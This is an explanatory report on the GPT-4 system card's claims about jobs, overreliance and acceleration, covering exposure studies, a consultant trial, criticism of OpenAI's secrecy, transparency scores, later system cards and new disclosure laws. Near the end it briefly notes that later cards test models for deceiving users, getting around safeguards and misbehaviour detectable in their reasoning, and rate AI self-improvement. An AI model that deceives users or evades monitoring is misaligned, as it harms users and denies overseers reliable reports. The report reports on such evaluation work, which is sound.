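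"GPTs are GPTs" used O\*NET, a database that breaks 1,016 American occupations into 19,265 tasks. A task counts as directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. Other tasks count as exposed only with extra software built on the model, such as a legal research tool that finds relevant cases. The researchers and people experienced in reviewing OpenAI's models rated the tasks, and GPT-4 rated them separately.

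| Exposed tasks counted | Human raters | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct exposure only | 15% | 14% |
| Direct exposure, plus half of the tasks needing extra software | 31% | 35% |
| Direct exposure, plus all of the tasks needing extra software | 47% | 56% |

The best-known results use the middle measure. About 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The second figure depends heavily on how the measure counts extra software. By the human ratings, only 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to a language model alone, but up to 49% could if developers built all the extra software.

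The study supports OpenAI's expectation that AI would affect educated workers. O\*NET sorts occupations into five levels by the preparation they require. No workers at the lowest level were in occupations where more than half the tasks were exposed, compared with 34.5% at the fourth level and 26.5% at the fifth. Occupations that rely on programming and writing tended to be more exposed, while those that rely on science and critical thinking tended to be less exposed.

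But exposure doesn't necessarily mean displacement, because Eloundou and colleagues deliberately don't distinguish between tools that help workers and tools that replace them. They also don't predict any dates. They concede that their raters didn't come from a wide range of occupations and often didn't know which job a task belonged to, and some results look odd, such as the fairly high exposure of barbers.

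People and GPT-4 also agreed on direct exposure only 80.8% of the time, which is not far above chance. If each had picked about 15% of tasks at random, they would have agreed about 75% of the time, because both would have left most tasks out. They matched much better on the broadest measure. The ratings describe the models of early 2023, so they are a poor guide to what AI can speed up now.

### What happened when consultants used GPT-4

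An outside team soon ran the kind of experiment on complex work that OpenAI had promised. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 trial of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and brief training in using it. The consultants had a reason to be careful because their results could affect their bonuses.

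About half of the consultants worked through 18 small tasks in developing and marketing a new shoe, all of which the researchers knew suited GPT-4. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster on average than the control group. Human graders scored answers about 30% higher than the control group's when consultants had only GPT-4, and 34% higher when they also had the training. Consultants who had done worse on an earlier task without AI improved the most.

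These gains are large, but they don't show how jobs will change. A firm whose consultants finish sooner might take on more clients or hire fewer people, and the experiment couldn't show which because it held both the staff and the work constant.

The effect on inequality is also uncertain. Dell'Acqua and colleagues compare their results with a study of customer support in which mainly the less skilled workers gained, and another of law exams in which weak students improved greatly while strong ones did worse. Among small-business owners in Kenya, however, AI advice helped the high performers, while the low performers tended to fare worse. AI may also widen the gap between people with and without work, even where it narrows the gap between colleagues.

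The other half of the consultants had to solve a business problem using figures and interviews. The researchers had designed the problem so that GPT-4 would mislead people unless they guided it well. Without AI, 84% got the right answer. With GPT-4, 71% did, and with GPT-4 and training, 60% did. The groups were small enough that the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be chance, but there is no sign that the training helped.

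At the same time, their answers' average coherence scores rose from 5.9 without AI to 6.9 with GPT-4 and 7.3 with GPT-4 and the training. The AI users also finished sooner, in about 31 minutes without the training and 26 with it, against 38 for the control group. Because the researchers chose a problem on which GPT-4 would mislead people, the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. They do show that OpenAI was right to worry about convincing mistakes, even among highly trained people working in their own field.

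## What critics said about the card's openness, and what later cards disclosed

In the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI withheld the model's size and other details of its architecture, as well as the hardware, training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Dell'Acqua and colleagues therefore had no published figure for the model's size and no detailed account of its training data when they studied consultants using GPT-4.

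OpenAI did say that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the usual design for language models, and that it was trained on public data, such as internet text, and data licensed from other companies. It also planned to share more technical details with unnamed outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

### What researchers objected to

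Several researchers complained that OpenAI had presented a product launch as science. In Vice's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy*, Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, which provides open-source AI tools, said it was hard to rely on results she couldn't verify or replicate. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thought "technical report" was a misleading name for a document without technical details. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Pride goes before destruction, a haughty spirit before a fall*, compared OpenAI with Coca-Cola, which can keep its formula secret but doesn't expect scientific credit for it.

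Other critics were more worried about harm. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI argued that people need to know a model's biases to decide where not to use it, and that they can't evaluate those biases without the training data. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that a company could fairly want to stop competitors from copying its model, but asked how outside researchers were supposed to suggest solutions when the model went wrong.

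Some critics were also suspicious of OpenAI's motives. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech said the company was just protecting its place in the market. Schmidt pointed out that hiding the training data also makes it harder for artists and writers to sue. *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023) raises the same possibility, and notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, did not reply when The Verge asked whether the company could rule out pirated material in the data.

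Sutskever defended the secrecy in several interviews that week. He told Fortune's Jeremy Kahn (2023) that the main reason was competition, and that safety would become an important reason as models grew more capable of harm. According to Mollman, he told The Verge much the same and added that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share its work so openly in its early years. The technical report gives the two reasons together, so readers could easily have assumed they mattered equally.

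Sutskever was mostly arguing against open-sourcing, which would let anyone run and modify the model. Many of the critics wanted much less. Luccioni, for instance, asked about the hours human evaluators had worked and the emissions from training. It is hard to see how anyone could do harm with those numbers, but a competitor might use the emissions to estimate the training compute. The commercial reason therefore applies to more of what OpenAI withheld than the safety reason does.

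### Which societal claims the missing facts would help to check

Researchers can test most claims about overreliance without knowing how OpenAI built GPT-4. They need access to the model, a group of volunteers and some questions with known answers. The trial with consultants worked this way.

They also need the model to stay the same. OpenAI promised developers access to a fixed version for at least three months after an update, which is too short to study whether people lose skills. Anna Rogers, whom Willison (2023) quotes, argued that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied" and should not become a universal baseline for research. This seems too strong for experiments on how people behave, but it is more persuasive for comparisons between models, because a researcher can't tell whether a closed model was trained on the test questions.

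OpenAI checked whether GPT-4's training data contained test questions. A minority of the exam questions had appeared there, so OpenAI scored each exam with and without them and reported the lower result. It also found that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, had been included in the training data by accident, and it left that benchmark out. Outsiders couldn't repeat these checks. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, cited by Marcus, added that OpenAI had begun to train its models on users' experiments, so a new test might not stay new for long.

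The exam scores matter for the claims about jobs, since a model that had memorised bar exam questions would be less useful to a law firm than readers would expect from its score. Outsiders could also have used the model's size and hardware to estimate what an answer cost to produce, and so whether GPT-4 would stay cheap enough to push wages down. But to measure displacement, they would mainly need information that even complete instructions for building the model would not have included: which firms used GPT-4, for which tasks, and what happened to their staff.

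Disclosure can worsen acceleration, the very problem researchers want to study. Publishing GPT-4's training compute would help outsiders judge how soon a rival could match the model, and so how much a delay would have achieved, but it would also help the rival. The unpublished launch forecasts, by contrast, are a list of questions and probabilities that wouldn't help anyone build a model, so neither of OpenAI's two reasons seems to justify leaving them out.

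### How GPT-4 scored for transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), makes some of these complaints measurable. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. The index has 100 indicators, and a developer scores 1 on each if it discloses the information and 0 if it doesn't. The score measures disclosure rather than conduct, so a developer can earn the point for "labor protections" by reporting that it doesn't protect its workers.

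GPT-4 scored 49 out of 100 in the May 2024 edition. The marks in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024) are very low for the facts that the technical report withheld, and just as low for effects on society:

| Subject | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|
| Training data | 2 of 10 |
| People who prepared the data, and outside partners | 1 of 7 |
| Outside access to the data | 0 of 2 |
| Computing power, hardware and environmental effects | 1 of 7 |
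| Effects on users and markets | 1 of 7 |

OpenAI earned the single point in the last row for explaining how it monitors use of the model. Stanford CRFM found no information on how many applications depended on GPT-4, which market sectors they served, how many people the model affected or where they lived. It also found no usage statistics and no way for users to get redress for harm. OpenAI had no published procedure for giving outsiders access to usage data.

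These gaps are more relevant to the system card's economic section than the missing model size is. OpenAI could have filled some of them without revealing much. For the point on market sectors, the index accepts a summary that is "potentially vague or incomplete", so a rough breakdown of business customers by industry could have been enough.

The system card improved GPT-4's score. Stanford CRFM cites it as the basis for points on the filtering of harmful data, the stages of training, the enforcement of usage rules and the monitoring of misuse.

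In the index's December 2025 edition, OpenAI scored 35 and came seventh of 13 companies, below the average of about 41. Stanford had revised the indicators by then, so the fall from 49 doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI published less.

### Whether the card showed that OpenAI was careful

*Decoding Intentions*, a paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, discusses the system card from a policymaker's point of view. Governments often have to guess whether an AI company means what it says about safety, and a card might help them decide. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published the paper in October 2023, when Toner was also a member of OpenAI's board.

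The paper is about costly signals. In CSET's definition, these are statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down or breaks its word. Anyone can say they care about safety, so words alone prove little. A company that stands to lose something is easier to believe. There are four kinds of costly signal:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test AI models.
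- Sunk costs are built in from the start, like the cost of a large testing facility.
- Installment costs fall due later, as when a developer agrees to continuing checks on its systems.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can offset them over time. Investment in models that are easier to interpret is one example.

OpenAI had spent months on testing before it released the GPT-4 system card, and it risked embarrassment by publishing a long list of its model's failures. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought that researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks had received the card well. They thought it was less effective as a broad signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it.

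OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a fairly inconspicuous "research preview". The model behind it was already in wide use, which is presumably why the company didn't publish safety tests as detailed as those for GPT-4. But ChatGPT's popularity alarmed other technology companies, and Google created a "green lane" to speed products through its internal reviews. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought this looked very much like the race to the bottom that OpenAI said it wanted to avoid. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* includes "not all signals are intentional" among its lessons.

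They contrasted this with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similarly capable product. They classed the possible revenue Anthropic gave up by waiting as an installment cost. In their view, the delay made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible and showed that it wanted to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have set off.

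The example fits well with the forecast that a later launch of GPT-4 would reduce acceleration. It is less clear as evidence of good intentions, because outsiders don't know about a delay unless the company tells them, and they can't easily tell whether the company chose to wait or just wasn't ready. OpenAI's own wait before releasing GPT-4 raised the same doubt.

According to Futurism, which cites an email seen by the New York Times, Altman reprimanded Toner for the paper and said it put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, was investigating the company over a data breach. He wrote that criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight".

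The board dismissed Altman that November and reinstated him within five days. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* repeats a report in The New Yorker that he had tried to force Toner off the board after their dispute over the paper. According to Fortune (2024), Toner said on a podcast that year that the situation reached a crisis after the paper was published. But she said the four board members behind the dismissal acted for the broader reason that they could no longer believe what Altman told them.

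### What later cards cover

OpenAI went on publishing system cards, but it did not keep the structure of the first one. Economic effects and acceleration largely disappeared as subjects:

| System card | Economic effects | Forecasts of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Own section | Own section, without figures |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Named as a topic for further research | None |
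| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | No section | None |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | No section | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | No heading in chapters 1 to 9 | No heading in chapters 1 to 9 |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | No heading from the overview to the threat models | No heading from the overview to the threat models |

The newer cards mostly describe how a model behaves in tests. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5 card that its standard test for forbidden content was no longer useful for detecting small changes, because recent models scored close to perfect.

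OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes chapters on health, hallucinations, attempts to get around the safeguards, and whether the model obeys restrictions. More than 25 pages are about monitorability, which is how well people or other software can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning. The chapter on hallucinations is about one page long. That chapter and the tests for deceiving users come closest to the GPT-4 card's section on overreliance.

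OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) returns to a subject related to acceleration in a chapter on AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. The card covers two models, Astra and Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated Astra "High" in this category and Sol lower. In April 2025, OpenAI had defined "High" to mean roughly that a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would.

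This is relevant to one of the three harms that OpenAI described in 2023, the earlier arrival of powerful AI. But the rating covers only what a model can do inside a laboratory, not how other companies will react to its launch. A model that can't do research could still start a race if it sold well.

OpenAI kept studying how people use its products and in September 2025, for example, published *How People Use ChatGPT* as a separate paper. Separate papers may suit the subject better, because a model's effects on work take years to appear and a card has to be ready on launch day. The disadvantage is that nobody has to consider those effects before the launch.

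### Whether OpenAI has to publish a card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get a separate card because it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who had contributed to the GPT-4 card, told TechCrunch that commitments to publish cards were voluntary and that each company decided whether and when to release one.

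The company's reason makes some sense if a card mainly warns about new and severe dangers, but less sense for effects on society. A cheap model that many businesses build into their products could easily change more jobs than a more capable one that few can afford, and people can rely too much on either.

Publication has become partly compulsory since Adler's comment. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, which the law defines as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a model like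 GPT-4.1 would cross the threshold, since OpenAI withheld the training compute for GPT-4.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, which would have addressed part of Schmidt's complaint. Developers must also prepare technical documentation, which regulators, but not the public, can request. Neither law requires developers to publish forecasts of how a launch will affect jobs or rival companies.
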